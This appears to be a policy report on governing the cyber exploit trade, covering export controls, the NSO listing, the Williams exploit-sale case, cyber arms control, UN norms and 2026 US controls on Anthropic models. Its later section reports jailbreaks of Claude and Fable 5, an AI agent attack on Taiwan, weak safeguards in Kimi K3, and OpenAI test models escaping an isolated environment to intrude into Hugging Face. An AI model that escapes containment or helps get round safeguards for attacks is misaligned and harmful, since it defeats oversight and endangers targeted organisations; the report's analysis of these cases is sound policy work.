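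The code never defines the "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" it covers, but officials have said the term means spyware, hacking for hire, and vulnerabilities and exploits. Export law fits some of these better than others. A company that breaks into a target's email from its own office and sends the customer the stolen messages may never export a controlled item. Some governments treat it as an export when a foreign customer uses software on a remote server without downloading it, but others may not, so a spyware company could change its legal position by changing how customers access its software.

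Much of the practical work of applying these controls is still undone. Britain's 2015 notice is the only national guidance devoted to the intrusion-software entries. One government told Bromley and Brockmann that it was still trying to recruit a technical expert to assess applications. Some officials have identified exporters by asking their own police and military which companies they buy surveillance tools from. This method is sensible, but it means that a government may be licensing the sales of a company it depends on for its own spying.

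### The blacklisting of NSO Group

In November 2021 the United States acted against companies that other countries had licensed. The Commerce Department added NSO Group and Candiru, both Israeli spyware firms, to its Entity List in the same decision that added COSEINC. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that the two firms' applications face a "presumption of denial".

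The Entity List restricts what a company can buy from the United States. An American firm needs a licence to send NSO a server or software, and officials will normally refuse. NSO could still sell Pegasus to any government that Israel approved, including those to which Israel supplied it as a diplomatic favour. The listing mattered because spyware companies need American products, and because banks, investors and customers avoid a company that Washington has listed.

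The listing seems to have had considerable effects. That month, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt, and the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell cyber products from 102 to 37. Neither can be attributed to the listing alone, because an international group of journalists had published a long investigation of Pegasus in July and Apple sued NSO in the same month as the listing. Still, a measure aimed at one company's purchases appears to have had more effect in a few weeks than eight years of Wassenaar entries, which had never bound Israel.

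### The Williams case

The best-documented recent sale of exploits to an adversary involved Peter Williams, an Australian who was general manager of Trenchant. Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris, finds zero-days and sells exploits to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

From April 2022 to August 2025, Williams used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. He sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and received $1.3 million. The contracts also promised him regular payments for follow-on support. He kept dealing with the broker after the FBI interviewed him about the thefts.

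Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. In the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, US attorney Jeanine Pirro calls such brokers "the next wave of international arms dealers". A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months on 24 February 2026. He admitted costing his employer $35 million, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

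That figure is less reliable than it seems. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* that Williams himself told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million, and that prosecutors then used his estimate against him. The court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of an earlier order for $1.3 million in restitution. Even so, he sold the tools for far less than they were worth to his employer, which could charge more for them partly because only allied governments had them.

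On the day Williams was sentenced, the United States sanctioned the broker Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The Justice Department has not named Williams's buyer, but details read out in court pointed to Operation Zero, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison*, and the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) names the company as the buyer. Operation Zero claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, according to Uren (2025). The Treasury said the company had passed the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026).

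The Treasury used its general powers against malicious cyber activity. The State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* notes that nobody had been sanctioned under that law before. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the act applies to foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens the country.

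### What the case says about export law

American officials described Williams's buyer as an arms dealer but prosecuted Williams for stealing trade secrets. That choice of charge doesn't show that export law excludes exploits, since some governments read it as requiring a licence to sell an exploit with technical support to a Russian broker. By the time Williams started selling, the United States was also requiring licences for nearly everything on its dual-use list that went to Russia. One of his prosecutors came from the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, and an export conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison per count, twice the maximum for stealing a trade secret.

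Prosecutors have not explained why they charged Williams with theft rather than an export violation. The theft charge required them to show that the components were valuable secrets belonging to Trenchant and that Williams took them. They likely avoided an export charge because they would have had to prove how the government classifies each component, perhaps with testimony about tools that allied agencies were still using. If so, the difficulty of fitting exploits into export categories affects prosecutions as well as licensing. The Raytheon engineer's case was simpler because missile guidance data clearly belongs on the munitions list.

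Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were "commercial products" and not classified government tools. That argument would have been a poor defence to an export charge, since the engineer's data was also unclassified.

Prosecutors could charge Williams with theft only because somebody else owned the exploits. If he had found the same flaws on his own, he would have stolen nothing, and the State Department could not have used its trade-secrets law against the buyer. Prosecutors would have had to rely on export law, as they would against an independent researcher who sells to a foreign broker. The Williams case leaves open whether an American court would convict such a researcher.

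Sanctions partly close this gap. An American who sells a home-made exploit to Operation Zero now breaks the law regardless of which list the exploit is on, because the sanctions prohibit dealing with that buyer. But the seller has to know who the buyer is, and a broker can trade under another name.

The case also shows that a licence requirement does little against someone who never applies for one. Williams sent the components through encrypted channels and took payment in cryptocurrency. The FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, and the company put Williams in charge of finding out how. Zetter reports that it dismissed one of his subordinates while he went on stealing. The theft was harder to notice than that of a missile because Trenchant still had all of its exploits. Better monitoring inside the company might have caught him earlier,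 but a stricter export list would not have.

### Whether controls reduced sales or moved them

Enforcing export controls can put a company out of business. FinFisher, a German firm that made spyware once sold by Gamma International, closed in 2022 after prosecutors in Munich investigated it for supplying Turkey without a licence. They charged four former managers in 2023, alleging that the company had routed the contract through a firm in Bulgaria to hide the sale. The threat of prosecution had apparently not stopped the original export.

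There is more evidence of companies moving. Korzak describes "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which a firm avoids licensing by shifting its offices to a country with weaker rules. Operation Zero's owner did something similar with sanctions when he set up a company in the United Arab Emirates to trade with Asia and the Middle East. The State Department thinks he did so partly to get around restrictions on Russian bank accounts. The broker Crowdfense is also based in the Emirates. Yet according to Bromley and Brockmann, the Emirates are among at least 22 states that belong to neither Wassenaar nor the EU but have adopted one of their control lists. A country can adopt a list and still grant licences freely, or seldom check who is exporting.

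The market is still large. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes a map of 435 entities in 42 countries with ties to the spyware trade. Only 49 are vendors, and the rest include investors, suppliers, holding companies and individuals. The map shows how many places a company can go, but a single count can't show whether the trade would have been larger without controls.

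National licence records can't show how much a stricter rule reduces total sales. Suppose a rule stops ten sales by Italian companies, but seven of the customers buy from a firm in Dubai instead. Italy's records would show ten fewer sales and a study of Dubai would show seven more, when the net reduction was three. To measure that reduction, a study would have to follow the customers across borders.

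The EU's published figures do not show which member states approved surveillance exports to which countries. In 2025, the EU began releasing more detailed data on these exports, covering licences from 2022 and 2023, but only 14 of the 27 member states supplied any. The data list the member states that issued licences and the destinations that applicants named, but do not link the two.

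## Treaties and norms: can states limit their own exploits?

Export licences restrict what a state's companies sell abroad, but not the exploits the state keeps for its own use. Nuclear diplomacy has also dealt with the spread of weapons separately from existing arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly keeps countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, while treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the missiles they already had. Limits on a state's own weapons are harder to agree on, because a government has to give up something useful and trust that its rival has done the same.

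States can control arms without disarming. The classic aims of arms control, quoted in the European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020), are to make war less likely, make it less violent if it comes, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) point out that two states can agree on limits above their current stocks, so that each may build more weapons but knows the other's limit.

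### What made earlier agreements possible

Nuclear and chemical treaties covered weapons that could be counted. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors watched the other do it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying them in 2023.

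Exploits fail this condition badly. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, ask how a state could count weapons that nobody can verifiably destroy and that their owner can keep regenerating. An agency could delete a hundred exploits in front of inspectors and keep copies elsewhere. The total would also be a poor measure of a state's power, since exploits vary so much in the access they give. Borghard and Lonergan think the skill of a state's hackers would be easier to assess, but a treaty can hardly cap skill, and many skilled hackers work for private companies.

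Nuclear inspectors can also track plutonium and enriched uranium by weighing, sealing and filming them. The chemical weapons treaty lists the ingredients of poison gas and lets inspectors into the factories that make them. But *Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* notes that a cyberweapon needs only modest equipment. This equipment looks the same as what any office uses.

Biological weapons are a closer but discouraging comparison. The 1972 convention bans them but does not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Ford (2011), a former American arms control official, writes that states could never agree on how to verify the convention because so many laboratories have equipment with both peaceful and military uses. He expects a ban on cyberweapons to face much harder problems than the biological treaty has.

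Fear also helped bring about nuclear arms control. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a direct communications link and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. No cyberattack has frightened governments in this way. Jason Healey and the political scientist Jack Snyder argue in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026) that hacking has never been destructive enough to produce anything like mutually assured destruction, though they think AI makes that outcome slightly more plausible. For now, the main rivals are all used to easy gains from hacking at little apparent risk.

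Chemical weapons also carry a stigma that hacking mostly lacks. People may be horrified when hackers shut down a hospital, but they object to the harm to patients, and few would condemn a government merely for owning an exploit. American generals have praised their own cyber operations in front of Congress, and it is hard to imagine them doing the same for nerve gas.

The timing of negotiations may matter too. In the ChinaTalk interview, Michael Sulmeyer recalls that about ten years ago, Israeli colleagues told him the Americans had started on cyber norms too late. They advised starting while a state has an advantage its rivals don't yet fully see, because the rivals will then give up options they don't much value. Once everyone has invested in a technology, they have more to lose by agreeing to limits. Sulmeyer asks whether that moment has already passed for AI.

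History supports this only in part. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925, after armies had used it for years, and banned its possession in 1993, when some had tens of thousands of tonnes in storage. The interview's host, Jordan Schneider, suggests one reason is that chemical weapons hadn't won anyone the First World War. The superpowers limited their missiles only after building thousands. States can therefore agree to limit weapons they already have when those weapons have proved disappointing or terrifying. Exploits have proved neither, and intelligence services use them every day.

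### The verification dilemma

Suppose states A and B each promise to keep no more than 50 zero-days, and B sends an inspector to A's hacking agency. If A shows the inspector its exploits, B learns of up to 50 flaws, which it can fix on its own machines, use against A, or report to the software's makers. A then loses its whole stock even though it kept within the limit.

A could instead show the inspector 50 sealed files, but B then can't tell whether they contain exploits or what A keeps elsewhere. The inspector can't verify an exploit without seeing it, and an inspector who sees it can make it useless. Nuclear inspections avoid this problem because inspectors can count missiles without disabling them.

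Complete openness about the 50 exploits would not be enough, because B also needs to know that there are no others. Hackers can write malicious software almost anywhere, so Borghard and Lonergan conclude that inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks. No government would allow this, because the inspectors would learn where its networks were weak and how to attack them.

States could also check on each other by spying, as the superpowers did with satellites. Satellites can photograph a missile base from space, but a spy who wants to see a rival's exploits has to break into the rival's computers. If the rival finds the intruder, it may have no way to tell a treaty monitor from an ordinary spy or the first stage of an attack, so verification could start the crisis that the treaty was meant to prevent.

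Borghard and Lonergan note that even if one state caught another cheating, it would still have to convince the treaty's other members, some of which can't judge the technical evidence. It might discover the violation months late. It would also have to choose a proportionate punishment, which is difficult if the violation caused no physical damage.

The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* replies that nuclear verification once looked hopeless too. American aircraft carrying radiation sensors detected the first Soviet test in 1949, and arms controllers later designed agreements around what such sensors could detect. The 1963 treaty, for example, banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground, where they were much harder to detect from a distance. This precedent is useful, but it doesn't make a limit on stockpiles verifiable, because an unused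 exploit gives off nothing to detect. It suggests limiting how states use exploits, which at least the victim can often detect.

### Ways round the dilemma

An agreement on targets would let states keep any exploits they liked but forbid attacks on, say, hospitals or dams. Several writers favour something similar. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* recommends regulating behaviour and outcomes instead of technologies. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued in 2015 that strategists should stop looking for one way to deter everything bad in cyberspace and concentrate on particular weapons. Her advice was about deterrence, but it also suits arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly because it bans certain uses of chemicals without trying to regulate all of chemistry.

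Banks are a promising subject for an agreement between states. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment argued that states share an interest in sparing the global financial system because they would all suffer if people stopped trusting it (Nextgov, *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?*, 2018). But that interest is weaker for a country under heavy sanctions, such as North Korea, which has less to lose from financial disorder. American officials blame North Korea for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

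Hidden access is a problem for any list of protected targets. A state that promises not to black out a city can keep secret access to the power company's network for five years without breaking that promise, and the access makes a later blackout possible. Banning the access as well would ban a good deal of spying. The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests* objects to norms partly because tools for spying and tools for attack differ mainly in what their owner intends.

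Escrow would apply to the stockpile itself. Each state could publish a digital fingerprint of every exploit it holds, a short code that matches only that file and reveals nothing about its contents. In a later dispute, the state could produce an exploit and prove that it had declared it, but it could never prove that it had declared them all. Leaving the exploits themselves with a neutral body would be worse, because a single theft could take every government's exploits.

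In his dissertation, the German computer scientist Reinhold proposed a technical way for states to jointly reduce their exploit stockpiles. In a version that he and his colleagues named ExTRUST, cryptography lets governments compare their secret lists and learn only which flaws appear on more than one. They can then report those flaws to the makers. This is clever because states give up little. A flaw that a rival also holds endangers its owner and is the one most worth fixing.

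The method's usefulness would depend on how many flaws the lists share. If two states each hold 100 flaws, drawn at random from a pool of 10,000 that are equally easy to find, they will have one in common on average, or ten if the pool is 1,000. The overlap would grow if both states searched with similar AI models. However, a state could leave its best exploits off its list, and could add thousands of guesses about where flaws might be to find out which ones the other side knows.

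Joint disclosure avoids secret lists. Two states could each promise to report 20 serious flaws a year, and the software makers could confirm that the reports were real. This is the easiest of these schemes to verify, because each state has to prove only that it reported flaws, not that it has none left. But a state with 100 good exploits might use an AI model to find 20 easy new flaws, report those, and keep all 100. The agreement would then fail as arms control, though it would still get 40 flaws a year fixed.

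### What counts as a cyberweapon

Governments also disagree about what to limit. Mulbry (2021), in *Arms Control 2.0*, contrasts the Wassenaar members' approach with that of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), whose members include China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Wassenaar's lists describe software by what it does to computers, while the SCO's agreement covers "information war", which it defines to include mass psychological "brainwashing" meant to destabilise a society and its state.

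Under the SCO's definition, a government could complain about malware that wrecks centrifuges, a program that helps people get round censorship, or a newspaper investigation into a president's hidden money. Western governments would call only the malware a cyberweapon, and critics think the SCO's definition is so broad because it is meant to justify censorship. A government could plausibly complain about such a newspaper investigation. American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin regarded the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, as an American operation against Russia, and that this was one reason he interfered in the 2016 election.

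The dispute has lasted for decades. Barmin, Jones and colleagues described it as one between an American emphasis on law enforcement and a Russian concern with arms control. In 2015, China, Russia and four Central Asian states proposed an international code of conduct for "information security" to the UN. In July 2026, Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reported that the authorities still saw the greatest danger in the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs.

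Western governments have moved somewhat closer to this view since 2016, as they now complain about foreign disinformation too. They still don't want a treaty that would let Russia treat journalism as an attack. A treaty limited to physical damage would avoid this dispute, but it would leave out what the Russian government says it fears most.

### The norms of 2015

States have agreed on standards of good behaviour that, unlike a treaty, have no legal force of their own. In June 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, completed the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). It proposes 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms", three of which bear on exploits.

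| Norm | What it asks of states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 13(f), critical infrastructure | Not to damage or disrupt infrastructure that serves the public, where this would breach international law | Hidden access that does no damage, and attacks that a state considers lawful |
| 13(i), malicious tools | To try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions | The tools a state makes and keeps |
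| 13(j), vulnerabilities | To encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share information about remedies | Whether a state must report the flaws it holds |

None of the three limits a state's stockpile of exploits. A government can encourage researchers to report flaws while keeping its own secret, as the United States does through its equities process. China can say that its reporting rule implements norm 13(j), although the rule also delivers flaws to an intelligence service.

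The norm on infrastructure was largely an American achievement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. It depends on international law, and the report adds that norms don't prohibit anything the law otherwise allows. States therefore have to say what they think the law allows, but Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 that have published a position. This leaves states much room to interpret the norm. Volt Typhoon, for example, has occupied American infrastructure for years, but if the group has only waited there, Beijing could argue that it has damaged nothing and so kept to the norm.

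### The blackout of 23 December 2015

The norm on infrastructure, which a Russian expert had helped to write, met its first serious test almost at once. According to a United Nations (2021) draft, member states agreed by consensus in resolution 70/237 to be guided by the experts' report. Another United Nations document dates the resolution to 23 December 2015. Hackers caused the first Ukrainian blackout that same day, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it.

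If the American charges are right, Russia appears to have broken the norm on the day the General Assembly endorsed it, and again a year later near Kyiv. Russia could have argued that the first attack was lawful, since it was already in an armed conflict with Ukraine and the laws of war sometimes permit attacks on a power grid that serves an army. Instead it denied responsibility, and nobody has shown that the first blackout, which hit homes in western Ukraine in winter, served a military purpose.

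The American charges came in October 2020, nearly five years after the first blackout and too late to discourage the second. Borghard and Lonergan expected this kind of delay to weaken enforcement. One case can't show that norms never work, because an attack that a government decided against leaves no record. But in this case norms don't seem to have held back a military agency with a clear opportunity.

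The norm has been more useful as grounds for complaint. On 13 July 2026, European governments condemned hostile cyber activity by groups they said Russia controlled. The following week, the EEAS's *EU Statement* to the UN called the use of such proxies irresponsible and contrary to the norms. European diplomats could have objected without agreed norms, but the norms let them cite a standard that Russia had accepted.

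A deal between the United States and China had a better start. In September 2015 the two governments promised not to steal each other's business secrets for commercial advantage, and Denning (2017) wrote that Chinese espionage then "plummeted". The security company FireEye also found a large fall, but dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. By late 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency was saying that China had gone well beyond what the deal allowed.

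Healey and Snyder credit sustained American political pressure for the decline. That seems right given the timing, and the pressure helps explain why the two cases differ. The United States had spent years making commercial theft a problem for its whole relationship with China, and had charged Chinese officers in 2014. Nobody put comparable pressure on Russia over Ukraine's power grid.

### The UN process in 2026

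A series of temporary UN groups discussed these norms until July 2025, when the last of them agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Two working groups, on cyber threats and on helping countries build their defences, are due to meet for the first time on 7 December.

The forum began with the old disagreement over whether states need new law. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian association's account of the July session, reports that Russia's delegation pressed for legally binding agreements. The EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) says the European Union wanted states to carry out the 11 norms they already have. Russia had also pushed for treaty negotiations in the earlier talks, and ORF America's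 *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* counts the absence of such negotiations from the 2025 outcome as a success.

Russia is asking for binding rules even though it is accused of causing blackouts in Ukraine. It may want a treaty that restricts information as well as code, and it may expect Western governments to obey such a treaty more strictly than it would.

Pakistan took a position between the two. Its delegate asked for clear commitments to keep healthcare, energy and water off limits in peace and war, and for "regulatory guardrails" on offensive cyber capabilities, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). These measures would go well beyond norm 13(f), which exempts lawful attacks.

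Such proposals will struggle, because the forum decides by consensus and any state can block them. States also kept out 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. A single state's objection was enough, with no reason required. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* says that many of the 50 were network operators and researchers, who know the most about how attacks work. It predicts useful but modest results, such as turning a directory of national contacts into a working channel for crises.

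Speakers raised AI repeatedly in July. The summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists France, Japan and Brazil among the concerned countries, and automated discovery of vulnerabilities among the dangers raised. The mechanism reviews its working methods only every five years. Paul Meyer, an adviser at the foundation ICT4Peace, had written in January that technology and great-power rivalry were outpacing the effort to agree on norms. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, nevertheless treats a permanent forum as progress.

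### Stability through constant contact

For eight years, the American military has followed a different theory of how restraint might come about. Under the doctrine of persistent engagement, Cyber Command operates continuously against rivals' hackers, disrupting their servers and exposing their tools, without waiting for a major attack. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, who supplied much of the theory, argue that states in cyberspace are always in contact and can't safely remain passive.

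They also expect this contact to produce stability. Schelling observed that rivals can settle on limits without discussing them, by watching each other's reactions. Suppose Russian hackers probe an American election office and lose their servers the next day, but face no response after stealing a diplomat's emails. If this happens often enough, Moscow learns which acts Washington will tolerate. Neither side has to sign anything or show an inspector its exploits, so the verification dilemma doesn't arise.

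Healey and Snyder doubt that the doctrine works. They argue that a successful strategy should have made attacks by states fewer or milder, and after eight years they see no obvious reduction. Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no rival that has backed down. Defenders of the doctrine can answer that things might have been worse without it, or that the successes are secret. Healey has asked since 2018 for a deadline and a measure of failure, because without them the response to every disappointment is to do more of the same.

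Their deeper objection is that rivals misread each other's moves. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. But real governments tend to see their own operations as reasonable and the other side's as treachery.

Tit-for-tat can break down even if states rarely misread each other. Suppose two states begin by holding back, then each copies what it thinks the other just did, but mistakes restraint for an attack 5 percent of the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that both are still holding back is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. If they never mistake an attack for restraint, both will eventually be attacking, and neither will have a reason to stop. A more forgiving strategy would help, as would a telephone line for asking what happened, but Healey and Snyder note that few such channels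 exist.

They also think the doctrine is better suited to rivals who want to manage a competition than to rivals who want to win it. The Pentagon's top cyber official has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". If China believes that this is the American goal, it has little reason to accept tacit limits that would leave it permanently behind.

Healey and Snyder don't propose a treaty, and find it hard to imagine how nuclear-style agreements could apply to hacking. They would rather see states strengthen their defences and use political pressure. Borghard and Lonergan also stop short of arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, such as better communication between rivals, which could keep a misread intrusion from turning into a wider conflict.

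### The United States, China and AI-run attacks

In 2015, besides business secrets, American and Chinese officials discussed a ban on peacetime attacks against each other's critical infrastructure. The Wilson Center's *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* said the ban would have been the first cyber arms control agreement. It never came about, and the two countries also appear to have no public understanding on attacks run by AI models.

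A recent attack on Taiwan's government suggests what such an understanding would have to deal with. Over four days in early July 2026, an AI system with up to eight agents mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). The Israeli firm that analysed the attack called it nearly autonomous but couldn't determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a culprit.

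A promise not to use AI in attacks would therefore be nearly impossible to verify, since even the victim may not know which model was used. The attack also amounted to espionage, which neither government is likely to give up. A pledge about effects would be more practical. Washington and Beijing could agree not to disrupt each other's water and power in peacetime, and to take responsibility for attacks from their own territory, whether a person or a model carried them out. Under norm 13(c) of the 2015 report, states already should not knowingly allow such attacks from their territory, so neither government would have to accept a new principle. Each would still have to trust the other not to use its hidden access.

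## Controls on AI models that find and write exploits

Licences and treaty limits apply to particular exploits, which are easy to copy and soon stop working. Some officials would rather control the AI models that produce them. The United States tried this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

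### Why a model looks easier to control

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models on servers they control. Customers send requests and get answers, but never receive the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can therefore refuse a customer, keep a record of requests, or switch the model off for everyone, while an exploit broker can do none of this after delivering the code.

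*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares hosted models with the network that carries messages between banks. A state that hosts the network's hub can cut others off or watch their traffic. Monitoring has already helped expose misuse of AI. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

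Few organisations can build AI models that find and write exploits. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows two to three and a half times each year. A regulator therefore needs to watch only a handful of companies, compared with hundreds of firms and individuals in the exploit trade.

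A model also stays useful after somebody patches a flaw, so controlling it affects a state's supply of new exploits. That supply matters most when exploits stop working quickly. A state whose exploits last six months on average, and that relies on a rented foreign model to replace them, would lose most of its stock within a year if the developer cut off its access.

### What weakens the control

Defenders need the same abilities as attackers. In July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, according to Aspen Digital. The staff had to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own machines.

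The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which the company had been testing with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models found an unknown flaw and got out. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Limits on who may use a model would not have prevented the intrusion, because the developer was the user. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to how companies release models and too little to how they run them.

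Attackers can also get past safeguards with a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 did this by presenting its work as defensive security testing. Real testers make the same requests and give the same reason, so a developer that blocks every suspicious request will also block many of those testers.

The control disappears altogether if the weights are stolen or the developer publishes them. A developer can't recall published weights or see what people do with them. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the safeguards easily. Users of Kimi K3, another downloadable Chinese model, may not need to, because British and American government testers found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.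 It completed the simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

### The letter of 12 June

In early June a researcher at Amazon found what looked like a jailbreak in Fable 5, the more widely used of Anthropic's two new models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Officials feared that people could use the method to carry out cyberattacks.

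On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise not require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had regularly used such letters to stop chip makers from selling to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic required a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person in the world.

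The letter's restrictions also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because of the rule on deemed exports. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time. A business customer may have hundreds of employees using one account, and may build the model into a product that thousands of other people use. Access by even one Canadian employee of a customer would have put Anthropic in breach. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter didn't restrict.

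People still dispute the reasons for the letter. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and that other models on the market could do the same things. One security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

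### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

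Mayer Brown thinks the second ground has some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter also covered users such as a hospital in Manchester or a bank in Tokyo. The firm calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

A more basic difficulty is that the models never left the United States. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that foreigners' use of software on a remote server was not an export if they received no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors doubted the department already had that power. An earlier rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May, covered only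 the weights of the largest closed models.

Commerce could instead have tried to regulate the models' output. An answer that gives a foreign customer a working exploit and an explanation of the flaw might count as controlled technology under the intrusion-software entries. But Just Security notes in a separate article that lawmakers designed export rules for single transfers of fixed information between known parties. A model continuously produces new text for anonymous users, and nobody can classify each answer before it goes out.

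An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours. The letter could work as a control even if its legal basis was weak, because a company will seldom risk criminal penalties to test whether the letter is valid.

### From the exemption to the withdrawal

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations named in a list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5.

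Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to the commentary *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic also published tests of the jailbreak on less capable commercial models, which Aspen Digital reads as indirect criticism of the ban.

The commentary argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Hoefer helps explain why people disagree about how much that matters. Under an "incremental-risk" approach, a government asks whether a model lets an adversary do something it couldn't already do with other tools. Under a "capability-based" approach, a government restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same one. Anthropic's defence is relevant only under the incremental-risk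 approach.

Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the capability-based approach too easily, because a government can't "un-export" a capability after it has spread. This is a strong reason to act early on model weights but a weaker one for hosted models, since the June shutdown showed that a developer can end access in a day. Customers would keep any exploits they had already written, but they couldn't use the model to make more. A government can therefore more safely wait for better evidence about a hosted model than about one whose developer plans to publish it.

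The letter led to tighter safeguards, though officials might have got them by asking. It burdened every customer, including defenders. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could control models more precisely by publishing technical criteria and using the category it keeps for new technologies to list the models that meet them. Every developer would then know in advance which models needed a licence, and a rival's complaint would matter less.

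### Review before release

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. Among other things, it set up a voluntary framework that lets companies show the government an advanced model up to 30 days before release so officials can assess the risks.

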